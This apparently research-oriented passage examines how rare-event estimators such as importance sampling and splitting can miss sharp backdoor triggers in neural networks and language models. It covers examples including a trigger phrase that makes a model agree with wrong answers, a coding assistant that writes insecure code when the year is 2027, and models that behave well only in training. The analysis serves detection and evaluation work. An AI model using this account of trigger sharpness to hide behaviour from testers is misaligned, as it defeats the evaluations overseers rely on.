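Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved a general version of this result. In their setting, failure means x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centered on γ. The example above has γ = 4 and k = 3/4. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But if the number of draws grows only polynomially, the estimate approaches the probability of x ≥ γ alone, and the relative variance calculated from the draws still looks reasonable. Arief and colleagues warn that the same risk applies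 to splitting and to the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the proposal in stages using the most extreme draws so far.

### Why the usual diagnostics look healthy

The standard error is computed from the sample variance of the weighted draws. In a run with no draws below −3, every weighted draw is either zero or smaller than 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the sample variance and the standard error are both small.

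The true variance is very different. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, give an exact formula for Gaussian proposals. When the reference distribution is a standard Gaussian and the proposal is centered on a, the mean square of a weighted draw is

E[f(x)² w(x)²] = exp(|a|²) × P(a Gaussian centered on −a lands in the failure set).

For a = 4, the first factor is about 8.9 million. A draw from a Gaussian centered on −4 has an 84% chance of landing below −3 and almost no chance of landing above 4, so nearly all of the variance comes from the side that the proposal misses. The true standard error of a 100,000-draw run is 8.6, about 40 million times the one the user sees.

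A misleadingly low sample variance can also end a run too early. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes the common practice of sampling until the estimated relative error is small enough. With a target of 1%, sampling in the example would stop after about 45,000 draws.

Many users also check the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted draws would carry the same information. It is meant to detect weight degeneracy, where a few draws have almost all the weight. If zᵢ = f(xᵢ)w(xᵢ) is the contribution of draw i, the effective sample size for the failure probability is

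(Σzᵢ)² / Σzᵢ² ≈ N / (1 + v),

where v is the sample relative variance of a single draw. It therefore contains the same information as the sample variance and misses the same regions. Here v is about 4.5, which gives an effective sample size of about 18,000 out of 100,000, and most users would be satisfied with that.

Another version uses the weights of all the draws, including those that did not fail. In this example it is usually below 100, because a few draws near zero have far larger weights than the rest. These weights don't depend on which inputs fail, so the low value is not evidence of a missing region. It would be just as low if only inputs above 4 failed, in which case the estimate would be correct.

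The effective sample size is more useful when the weights are uneven within a region the proposal reaches. Suppose failure requires five independent Gaussian variables to all exceed 4, and the proposal centers each of them on 4. By the formula above, the effective sample size would be only about 20 for 100,000 draws. Because the sample would contain thousands of failing draws, the user would see that something was wrong.

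### More than one way to fail

A standard approach is to use large deviations theory to find the most likely way for the system to fail, then choose a proposal that makes this kind of failure more likely. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples where the resulting estimator performs poorly. In some of them its variance shrinks more slowly than that of direct sampling, in others it grows as the event gets rarer, and it can even be infinite. In all of the examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

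In one example, failure means that the average of m independent terms is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. Each term is a Gaussian variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1. Failures with a high average are more likely, so the proposal raises the mean of each term from 0.5 to 1.5 by exponential tilting, which multiplies the term's density by an exponential factor. A draw with an average of −1.5 or less then gets an enormous weight. The mean square of a weighted draw grows roughly like e^(0.86m), while the failure probability falls from 8.4 × 10⁻³ at m = 10 to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at m = 100.

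Changing the limits in this example to 2 and −2 makes the variance infinite. Very negative averages become exponentially less likely the further out they are, but their weights grow exponentially. With these limits, the tilt is strong enough for the weights to grow as fast as the probabilities shrink, so the sum that gives the variance diverges. Glasserman and Wang fix each of their examples with an estimator that gives explicit weight to the less likely paths, which requires knowing those paths.

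Dieker and Mandjes (2003), in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, worked out when a single tilted proposal is enough. They call a proposal asymptotically efficient if the number of draws needed for a fixed relative error grows more slowly than any exponential as the event gets rarer. Let I(x) be the rate at which outcomes near x become exponentially unlikely, let F be the failure set, and let ξ be the tilt. Under mild conditions on F, the proposal is efficient if and only if

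inf over all x of [I(x) − ξ·x] + inf over x in F of [I(x) + ξ·x] = 2 × inf over x in F of I(x).

For a standard Gaussian, I(x) = |x|²/2, and the condition means that a proposal aimed at the most likely failing point a is efficient exactly when no failures lie inside the ball of radius 2|a| centered on −a. In one dimension, for example, a proposal aimed at 4 is efficient only if no point between −12 and 4 fails. The limit k < 3 in the result of Arief and colleagues comes from this same condition.

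Under convexity conditions, at most one tilt can be efficient, and none is if two failing points are tied for most likely. Dieker and Mandjes illustrate the problem with two independent averages of n standard Gaussian variables, where failure means that the first reaches 1.5 or the second reaches 1. The most likely failure has the first average at 0 and the second at 1. If the proposal is centered there, the required number of draws grows like e^(7n/8), which is faster than the e^(n/2) growth for direct sampling.

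Choi and Glynn studied what importance sampling estimates when the proposal is badly aimed and there are too few draws. They also consider averages of n terms, and let the number of draws grow as e^(rn). The estimator then behaves as if the failure set contained only the points that this many draws can reach. As r increases, the draws reach more of the set and the estimate rises towards the true value. The required number of draws is roughly exp(D), where D is the relative entropy between the reference distribution restricted to the failure set and the proposal. This is the average, over true failures, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second. In the example with limits at 4 and −3, exp(D) is about 5 × 10¹¹ draws. It would be about 4 if only the upper side failed.

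Increasing the number of draws may not improve the estimate over a very wide range of sample sizes. In one of Choi and Glynn's examples, failure means that the average of n standard Gaussian variables is above 1 or below −1.2, and the proposal is centered on 1. Their formula implies that accuracy improves up to about e^(0.44n) draws and then stays the same until about e^(2.42n) draws. With n = 20, the relative error would stay at about 1% from roughly 7,000 to 10²¹ draws.

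### When a missed region does no harm

An error of 1% rarely matters for a probability this small. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that variance is the wrong criterion in such cases, because it is dominated by draws that will never occur in practice. They propose probabilistic efficiency, which requires the estimate to be close to the true value with high probability when the number of draws is moderate. Suppose the proposal covers a region with probability p₁ and misses one with probability p₂, so that p = p₁ + p₂. With probability at least 1 − ε, the relative error is at most

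√( v₁ / (n(ε − nq₂)) ) + p₂/p,

where n is the number of draws, v₁ is the relative variance for the covered region, and q₂ is the chance that a single draw lands in the missed one. The error is small if the proposal works well on the region it covers, no draw is likely to land in the missed region, and the missed region has a negligible share of the probability. There is also a weak version of the criterion, which only requires the relative error to stay below 100%. An estimate that was always 98% too low would pass.

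Bai and colleagues support this argument with experiments. They reran Glasserman and Wang's example with 10,000 draws, using one estimator aimed only at the upper side and another that covers both sides. At m = 100, both estimated the failure probability as 1.34 × 10⁻¹⁴, although the variance of the one-sided estimator explodes. The lower side accounted for only 0.8% of the failure probability at m = 10 and a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at m = 100.

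They also estimated how often random noise changes the answer of a small handwritten-digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons. An exact optimization method found the most likely failing noise pattern, then repeatedly found the next most likely one outside the half-spaces already covered. Finding the first 100 took a week, and there were probably many more. Yet proposals aimed at anywhere from 1 to 41 of these patterns gave almost the same estimates, which also agreed with 10 million direct samples at the noise levels where direct sampling found failures.

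An exact search matters here because one guided by gradients or chance may find a less likely failure region first. Bai and colleagues prove that aiming at the single most likely failing point is enough under standard large-deviations conditions, provided there are finitely many failure regions and no tie for the most likely point. In the example with limits at 4 and −3, that point is −3. If the search had found that side, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10⁻³, only about 2% too low.

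The draws alone do not show whether an omission is harmless or serious. The table compares three failure sets using the same 100,000 draws from the proposal centered on 4.

| Inputs that fail | True probability | Typical estimate | Visible relative error | True relative standard error | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% | 0.7% | none |
| x > 4 or x < −8 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% | about 170,000% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
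| x > 4 or x < −3 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% | about 630,000% | 98% |

In practically every run, the user would see the same numbers in all three cases. The second row supports Bai and colleagues, since the estimate is fine despite the enormous variance. But the third row also meets their condition that no draw is likely to land in the missed region. That condition keeps the huge weights out of the estimate, but it also prevents the user from learning that the region exists. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that users would need diagnostics to detect when the assumptions fail, and they recommend the older criteria wherever finding all the important regions is feasible.

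Without assumptions about the failure set, only direct sampling can bound the probability of an undiscovered region. If N direct draws contain no new kind of failure, the 3/N limit applies to the total probability of the undiscovered regions. Showing that they add less than 10% to an estimate p therefore takes about 30/p draws. Estimating p itself to within 10% by direct sampling takes about 100/p draws, so importance sampling with this check reduces the number of draws by at most a factor of about three.

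A precaution that needs less computation is to take half the draws from the reference distribution and half from the proposal, and calculate the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 2. In the example with limits at 4 and −3, about 67 of the 100,000 draws would fall below −3, and the typical error would be about 12%. But the mixture finds a hidden region only if 50,000 direct draws would find it. Choi and Glynn show that, on their logarithmic scale, a mixture is exactly as accurate as its best component.

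Any stronger guarantee requires knowing something about the shape of the failure set. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, then aim proposals at every important point of the enclosed set. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The boundary is guaranteed to contain every failure only if the failure set is monotone, meaning that increasing any coordinate of a failing input never makes it safe. The example breaks this condition because −3.5 fails and 0 does not. The yellow-square backdoor breaks it too, since brightening every pixel of the sign would eventually erase the square.

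## What makes a triggered behavior hard to reach step by step

Splitting can approach a backdoor gradually only if near misses, inputs that almost contain the trigger, tend to score higher on the level function than other inputs. If the trigger is a yellow square on a stop sign, a stop sign with half the square is a near miss. Suppose near misses make up 1 in 1,000 inputs and each round keeps the top tenth of the particles. If every near miss survives, they make up 1 in 100 particles after one round and 1 in 10 after two. If only a tenth of them survive, the same rate as for inputs in general, they stay at 1 in 1,000 after every round. A trigger is sharp when its near misses survive at about the same rate as other inputs, because a partial trigger barely changes the score.

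A trigger can therefore be sharp for one level function and not for another. Its sharpness also depends on the search's moves, which determine which inputs count as near. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose backdoor requires both the word "[DISRUPT]" in the instruction and a certain robot state. With the robot in that state, the exact word set off the backdoor 67% of the time, and lowercase or spaced versions did so 69% of the time. Plain-language versions such as "disrupt" and "attack now" never did. A search that varied the trigger's spelling would find many nearby inputs that also set off the backdoor, but one that reworded it while keeping the meaning might find none.

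### Rarity, jumps and isolation

A failure can be rare without being sharp. Splitting estimates the Gaussian tail with probability 10⁻⁹ using about 73,000 independent draws, because every step towards the tail raises the score. Conversely, a trigger that appears in 1% of prompts could be perfectly sharp, and 300 direct samples would have a 95% chance of including it.

Jumps in the level function are a separate problem, and often a manageable one. *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) studies networks such as power grids, where many components either work or don't. The level function then takes a limited set of values, and many particles tie. Standard subset simulation has no way to choose which of the tied particles belong to the top tenth, and this can cause large errors. The adaptive version adjusts the number of particles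 and the share it keeps, so that enough of them pass each threshold. This works when the jumps still lead step by step towards the failure set. The problem is more serious when all the particles have the same score, a case the paper also mentions, because the standard method can then get stuck and never reach the failure set. Adding particles until one scores higher would solve this, but on a plateau that surrounds the failure set it amounts to direct sampling.

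Neural networks are usually built from continuous functions, so a tiny change in the numbers fed into the network produces a small change in its output. But a continuous function can be almost flat over a huge area and then rise steeply, and on the flat part it helps a search no more than a step function would. Continuity helps even less with text, because no prompt lies halfway between two tokens. Whether a search can reach the behavior step by step therefore depends on whether inputs that almost trigger it give a signal the search can use.

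Some backdoors also activate on inputs that nearly meet the trigger condition. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in an object detector that activates when two objects in a scene have a certain spatial relation. The backdoor also activated in between 0.47% and 3.92% of video frames where the relation did not hold. In the video the researchers examined most closely, these false activations came from frames very close to the boundary of the trigger condition. Such activations would help a search that was already near the boundary, but they might occur too close to it to guide a search from far away.

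A region is isolated if particles cannot move into it from elsewhere. The four regions in the quadrant example were isolated but not sharp, since the score rose steadily within each quadrant and the first population could have particles in all four. A region can also be sharp without being isolated, as the next example shows.

### A route that the score doesn't show

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let the system fail when x₁ > 5 or x₂ < −4. The x₁ region has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the x₂ region 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, as in the two-region example from structural engineering. In that example, both parts of the score rose towards failure, at different rates. The score here is x₁ − 5 when x₂ is at least −4, and it jumps to a failing value when x₂ drops below −4. An input with x₂ = −3.9 therefore scores no higher than one with the same x₁ and x₂ = 0.

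A run with 500 particles that keeps the top tenth climbs along x₁ through six thresholds, the last at 4.75, and so produces seven populations. The score ignores x₂ until the run reaches the region, so x₂ remains a standard Gaussian variable in every population. If the 3,500 particles were independent draws, the expected number with x₂ below −4 would be 3,500 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.11, and the chance of no hits would be e^(−0.11), or about 90%. Real particles are correlated, so the chance of missing the region is higher.

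A particle that lands in the x₂ region has a failing score, so it survives every later threshold, and its descendants' share of the particles grows about tenfold each round. The table gives approximate results for each case, again assuming the particles are independent.

| First population with a hit in the x₂ region | Share of runs | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| First | 1.6% | 2 × 10⁻³ |
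| Second | 1.6% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Third | 1.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fourth | 1.5% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fifth to seventh | 4.4% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The true value is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. About 90% of runs underestimate it by a factor of 110, and only the 1.5% that first hit the region in the third population come close. Runs with a hit in the first population overestimate it by a factor of about 60 and account for nearly all of the average estimate. This is another example of apparent bias, here with a failure set that can be described in one line.

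Breitung showed that the estimate for this same failure set can depend on the level function. With a level function that rises steadily in both directions, subset simulation gave about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaced the x₂ part with an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near the center and reported an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

However, the printed formula for that curve should not produce this result. With the sign flipped so that higher means closer to failure, its flat part scores −0.5, which is higher than x₁ − 5 for any x₁ below 4.5. Sorting the particles by score therefore sorts practically all of them by x₂, which leads the run to the correct region. The curve rises by only 0.002 as x₂ goes from 0 to −1, but splitting uses only the order of the scores, so even a tiny difference is enough if nothing else in the score varies more.

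When the curve is multiplied by ten, however, its flat part has a score of −5, the same as an input with x₁ = 0, and ordinary variation in x₁ hides the slope. An input can pass the first threshold on the x₂ side only if x₂ is below about −3.05, which is true of roughly 1.2 inputs in 1,000. About 44% of runs with 500 particles would start with at least one such input, compared with 1.6% that start with a hit when the score is a step. Although this level function is smooth, most runs still begin with no particle that the score would lead towards the main failure region. A trigger is sharp when the signal from near misses is small compared with the other variation in the score, however large that signal is in absolute terms.

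### Three tokens out of 50,000

An example with text illustrates how much partial credit helps. Suppose an input consists of three tokens, each drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the system fails on exactly one combination. The probability of failure is then (1/50,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If the score counts how many tokens are correct and in the right place, the probability splits into three factors. About 6 in 100,000 inputs have at least one correct token. Of those, 1 in 50,000 has at least two, and of those, 1 in 150,000 has all three. These factors are much smaller than the usual 0.1, so a standard run with 1,000 particles would probably start with every particle tied at zero. A version that enlarges each population, as Chan and colleagues propose, can overcome this. A relative error of 10% requires about 300 successes per level, which takes 5 million, 15 million and 45 million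 independent draws for the three levels, or 65 million in total.

Finding the trigger takes much less computation than estimating its probability by splitting. A tester can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the one that raises the score, and repeat this for the other two positions. A tester who knows the combination, and knows that no other combination fails, can then calculate the probability directly.

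If the score changes only when all three tokens are correct, every wrong guess gives the same result and rules out only itself.

| When the score rises | Tries needed to find the trigger | Draws for a 10% error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With each correct token | at most 150,000 | 65 million |
| Only when all three are correct | up to 125 trillion | 12,500 trillion |

At a thousand tries per second, 150,000 tries take two and a half minutes, and 125 trillion take about 4,000 years.

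Computer scientists who study search algorithms use the same contrast with strings of bits. In *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, Lehre and Oliveto (2017) describe a function called OneMax, which counts the ones in the string, and another called Needle, which is 1 if every bit is one and 0 otherwise. They note that on Needle, evaluating any other string gives no information about where the optimum is, because all the other strings have the same value. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, measures the difficulty of such problems by the average number of evaluations that the best possible algorithm needs in the worst case. For most problems, algorithms that adapt to earlier results need far fewer evaluations than those that don't, but Doerr gives Needle as an exception where adapting brings no benefit. If every miss returns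 the same value, the results give an adaptive search no reason to change its next guess, so a list of guesses fixed in advance would do just as well.

A score that leads the search away from the trigger can be worse than a flat one. Lehre and Oliveto analyze a simple algorithm that flips each of n bits with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well. On a trap function, which leads the search away from the optimum until every bit is wrong, the algorithm needs on the order of nⁿ steps. For 20 bits that is about 10²⁶ steps, although there are only about a million possible strings to guess from. Backdoors could contain traps of this kind if their designers trained the network to behave especially well on near misses. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained backdoored models to stay honest on decoy phrases that shared part of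 the trigger's wording, though the purpose was to test a detection method.

A tester can face something close to the all-or-nothing case with a real language model. One of Khilar's models answers factual questions correctly, but agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so four uniformly random tokens would match it with probability 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. Khilar notes that training on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, which would make the failure set larger than a single string.

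A tester who knows what to look for can easily give partial credit. Yang and colleagues estimated how often a language model's output contains several chosen tokens in a given order. Their score rises with the probability of the next missing token, then moves on to the following one when that token appears. Someone testing for an unknown backdoor cannot write such a score because they don't know which tokens are required. Any partial credit has to come from the network's own response to near misses.

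### The argument premise by premise

The argument that splitting gives a wrong estimate for a backdoored network rests on six premises. Some concern particular networks or their users and can be checked only by measurement, while others depend on how the tester sets up the run.

1. *Triggered inputs have a positive probability under the reference distribution.* This is partly empirical, since it depends on what people type or what a camera sees, and partly the tester's choice of distribution. If the probability is zero, zero is the correct contribution from the backdoor.

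2. *The run is unlikely to draw the trigger by chance.* This is arithmetic once the trigger's probability t is known. A run with M independent evaluations misses the trigger with probability of about e^(−Mt). With 10,000 evaluations and t = 10⁻⁶, that is 99%.

3. *The network responds to near misses as it does to ordinary inputs.* This is empirical, and it is the premise most open to doubt. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows one policy if the trigger is present and another if it isn't, which makes the trigger perfectly sharp. But their own tests found that fragments of a trigger often work as well, to a degree that varies from model to model.

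4. *The level function has no other source of information about near misses.* This depends on the tester's choice of score and, for each score, on measurement. A network's output may be the same for a near miss and an ordinary input while its internal activations differ.

5. *The moves do not favor the trigger.* Random changes to a prompt generally don't. A tester could instead propose text that the suspect model generates, because models often memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. Whether this brings the trigger within reach is empirical.

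6. *Triggered failures make up a large part of the total failure probability.* This is empirical too. If they make up only a small part, missing them does little harm.

If the first five premises hold, it follows almost mathematically that most runs miss the backdoor. If the sixth also holds, the estimates from those runs are badly wrong. Such a run returns either zero or, as in the glare example, a believable probability for some other failure.

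If the third premise fails, the search gets easier because near misses raise the score, and those that trigger the behavior enlarge the set of failures. In the three-token example, suppose any single correct token in its place set off the backdoor half the time. The failure probability would then rise from 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and 100,000 direct samples would have a 95% chance of finding a failure without any level function.

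An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) bears on the fourth and fifth premises. It used a language model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely had anything to do with the backdoor, so the model's own output was a poor source of candidates in this case. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor because it isn't obsessive. A score based on the model's activations still ranked it second out of 512. A level function that measured only the bad behavior would probably have scored this question like any other.

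The same result shows that such scores can also rank irrelevant texts highly. The texts ranked first and third were a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic, neither related to the backdoor. A splitting run that used this score would keep the near miss, but it would also copy the irrelevant texts, and some of those copies could displace the near miss in later rounds.

### A wrong estimate or the wrong inputs

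A splitting run that misses a backdoor completely may still give a correct estimate, depending on how often triggered inputs occur under the reference distribution and whether that distribution matches the inputs the system's users will send.

Some triggers never appear in ordinary use. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), planted a harmless one during its initial training. A particular sequence of nine Latin tokens makes the model switch from English to French. Users who don't know the sequence have practically no chance of typing it, so a probability estimate of zero is right for them. That estimate doesn't apply to someone who knows the sequence and can cause the switch at will.

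Adding such people to the reference distribution greatly increases the failure probability. If one query in a million comes from someone who knows a trigger that always works, the probability is at least 10⁻⁶, even if random typing would produce the trigger only once in 10¹⁴ queries. But the one-in-a-million rate is an assumption about people, which running the network cannot test. Knowing what the backdoor does when active, and whether anyone is likely to know the trigger, would be more useful here than a precise value of p.

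A trigger can also be a date or a setting that will occur in use but is missing from the tests. Suppose a coding assistant writes insecure code whenever the prompt says that the year is 2027, and a tester draws all the test prompts from conversations recorded in 2026. The estimate can be accurate for those prompts but no longer apply a few months later. More samples from 2026 or a better level function would not help, as long as the method estimates the probability over the same prompts. Including later dates would help, but the tester has to think of that condition beforehand, which is harder than sampling it. If 1 in 1,000 test prompts mentioned 2027, about 3,000 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

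Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss a harder version of this, in which a model uses clues to distinguish training from use and behaves well only in training. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic action under an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input that could occur in use. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident on some strange input.

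A wide distribution ensures that the possible inputs include the trigger, but it makes the failure probability hard to interpret. If the tester gives the dangerous setting a weight of 10⁻³, the failure probability will be near 10⁻³, and if the weight is 10⁻⁶, it will be near 10⁻⁶. It matters mainly whether the probability is higher than harmless accidents could explain. The wide distribution also brings back the problem of missed regions, because the trigger now has a small positive probability and a splitting run can miss it for all the reasons above.

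The clearest case of a wrong estimate is a trigger that ordinary users do produce from time to time. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports that the word "petrichor" has a frequency of 0.000042 in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If a model misbehaved in every conversation containing that word, its failure probability on conversations like those in WildChat would be at least 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. A run with 3,500 independent evaluations and no signal from near misses would have an 86% chance of missing the trigger. The reference distribution is the right one here, so an estimate near zero is wrong. Direct sampling would need about 71,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including the word.

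Many natural triggers are common enough that splitting is unnecessary. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors triggered by combinations of one to five ordinary words, using 5,000 harmless queries for each configuration. One-word triggers went off on 0.8% to 1.2% of these queries, depending on the model, and five-word triggers on about 0.1%. A tester would probably set off any of these backdoors within a few thousand direct samples, but would still have to recognize the bad behavior.

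Attackers have a reason to avoid such frequent accidents, since each one could reveal the backdoor. *The Model Plants the Trigger* lists low frequency in ordinary conversation among the properties of a good trigger. Estimation is therefore a problem for triggers that are too rare for direct sampling to find but common enough to go off in use. With a million test queries, direct sampling would probably find any trigger more frequent than about 3 in a million. A trigger just below that rate could still go off nearly 3,000 times in a service that handles a billion queries.

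## How rare-event estimators have performed on neural networks

Since 2018, researchers have tried several splitting and importance-sampling estimators on neural networks. Those discussed here return a positive estimate only if they reach a failing sample. None of the tested networks had a planted backdoor, so the experiments show how well the estimators handle rare failures in general. The estimators' behavior on a sharp trigger has to be inferred from their level functions and proposals.

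The estimators also differ in what they treat as random. Some draw random inputs and estimate how often the network fails on them. Others fix one prompt and estimate how often a language model, which picks each token at random, produces a bad answer.

### Splitting on images

In their image experiments, Webb and colleagues define the reference distribution by adding random noise to one picture, up to a fixed limit per pixel. The level function works like the road-sign score, with the highest-scoring wrong class in place of "speed limit". They also describe similar scores for a network that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions, where a score of zero or more means the network has violated a safety property.

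"A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness" reports that splitting reproduced the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and also worked on larger networks. Formal verification proves whether any input in a given range causes a failure, so it would find even a sharp trigger in that range, but it takes too much computation for most networks in use.

The splitting method could find a trigger only if a picture within the noise limit contains it. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.1, and the trigger is a bright patch of nine pixels in a dark corner. No picture within the limit contains the patch, so the correct estimate would be zero.

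If the nine corner pixels can take any brightness and the backdoor activates when all nine are above 0.9, the probability of activation is 10⁻⁹. If the score stayed the same until all nine were above 0.9, a run that evaluated 10,000 pictures would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of activating the backdoor.

The stopping rule could turn such a miss into false reassurance, because Webb and colleagues call a failure "probably-unsatisfiable" when the run returns zero. The running product shrinks by about the same factor in every round, whether or not the particles are getting closer to the trigger. With a factor of 0.1 and a minimum of 10⁻¹², the run stops after 13 rounds and returns zero, even though the patch has a probability of 10⁻⁹.

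### Searching for rare prompts

Wu and Hilton studied the problem in small language models, counting it as a failure when the model predicts a particular token next. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, in which every token is drawn independently. To get reference values, they ran models with one, two and four layers on 4.3 billion prompts per distribution. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimator a budget of 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling would usually find no failures.

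They built two importance-sampling methods that use gradients to search for prompts. Both try to raise the target token's logit, which is the raw score the model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the distribution at each position i separately:

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

Here pᵢ is the original token distribution, sᵢ(x) is the average gradient of the target logit with respect to token x at that position, and T controls how much weight the gradient gets. The method averages the gradient over prompts drawn from the proposal, which depends on sᵢ, so it alternates between refining sᵢ and refining the proposal.

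Because ITGIS treats the positions separately, it can miss combinations. Wu and Hilton give the example of a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Their second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), therefore scores the whole prompt and uses the proposal

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target logit. It samples from this proposal by a random walk that replaces one token at a time, with a gradient suggesting the replacement.

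Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling generally did better than methods that extrapolate from ordinary activations. But their loss function is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they transformed each estimate x into axᶜ + b, with a, b and c fitted to minimize the loss. A positive b makes every zero estimate positive. The fit uses the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu later ran both search methods without this correction and found that the estimates for the rarest tokens were frequently zero.

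These were ordinary rare outputs, and gradients could guide the search. A sharp trigger should be harder to find. If the trigger is Khilar's four-token "Quartz ledger:" and the target is the first token of the wrong answer, ITGIS would need individual trigger tokens to raise the target logit on average, with almost any tokens in the other positions. MHIS can respond to combinations of tokens, but it changes one token per step, so it needs a path of partial triggers that don't lower the logit much. If partial triggers have no effect, both searches favor prompts that raise the logit for unrelated reasons. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input.

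### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu's splitting method, GA-AMLS, searches over activations instead of prompts. Each particle is a vector of 512 numbers from the end of the model. The level function is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, which varies smoothly with the vector. To get a distribution to sample from, Parulekar and Liu recorded the activations for ordinary prompts, rescaled them to remove correlations, and fitted each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

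Splitting was tested on 256 tokens with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, using the same models and prompt distributions as Wu and Hilton. It returned zero much less often than the two search methods. Its main competitor was Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which extrapolates from ordinary activations and tends to overestimate. When the loss treated over- and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods were nearly tied on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily.

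Some of the splitting estimates were far too low, most clearly for the hexadecimal prompts. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to the fitted distribution, whose tails did not match those of the real activations. Their diagnostics suggested that poor particle movement was not the main cause. Estimates for the same token varied little between runs compared with the spread of errors across tokens, so repeating a run would not have revealed the problem. These failures differ from those in the structural examples because the particles came from a substitute for the reference distribution, although the level function marked the failure region exactly.

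A backdoor would make the substitution much more serious. Working with activations lets a particle move smoothly from an ordinary activation to one that produces the target token, even if no real prompt lies in between. But the fitted distribution may assign the wrong probability to the region where the particle arrives. Suppose two models have the same final layer and the same activations on ordinary prompts, but one has a backdoor in its earlier layers. If the prompts used for fitting don't include the trigger, both models get the same fitted distribution and level function, and therefore the same estimate, apart from random error. That estimate would also be the same whether users typed the trigger once in a million prompts or once in a trillion.

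The method would give a correct answer only if the sample used for fitting contained triggered activations in the right proportion. Anyone who collected that sample by direct sampling would already know how common the trigger is.

### Severity scores for whole answers

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, which applies subset simulation to prompts. The method deals with complete answers and needs no access to the model's internals. Each particle is a list of 200 Gaussian numbers, which a fixed formula turns into a 40-token prompt using the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of a second model, called the surrogate. Small changes to the numbers change the prompt gradually, although the prompts are mostly meaningless strings.

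The experiments used two level functions. One is the length of the answer, with failure at 20,000 tokens in most tests. The other measures how repetitive the answer is, with failure at 0.99 out of 1. The table shows some of the runs, each with up to 1,000 particles per round. OLMo and Qwen3-14B served as their own surrogates, and the two commercial models received prompts built using Qwen3-0.6B.

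| Model | Behavior | Thresholds | Model calls | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Long answer | 479, 992, 20,000 | 2,800 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Qwen3-14B | Repetition | 0.38, 0.57, 0.65, 0.99 | 3,700 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-5.4 | Long answer | 3,706, 20,000 | 1,900 | 1.3 × 10⁻² |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Long answer | 878, 1,719, 8,118, 20,000 | 3,700 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

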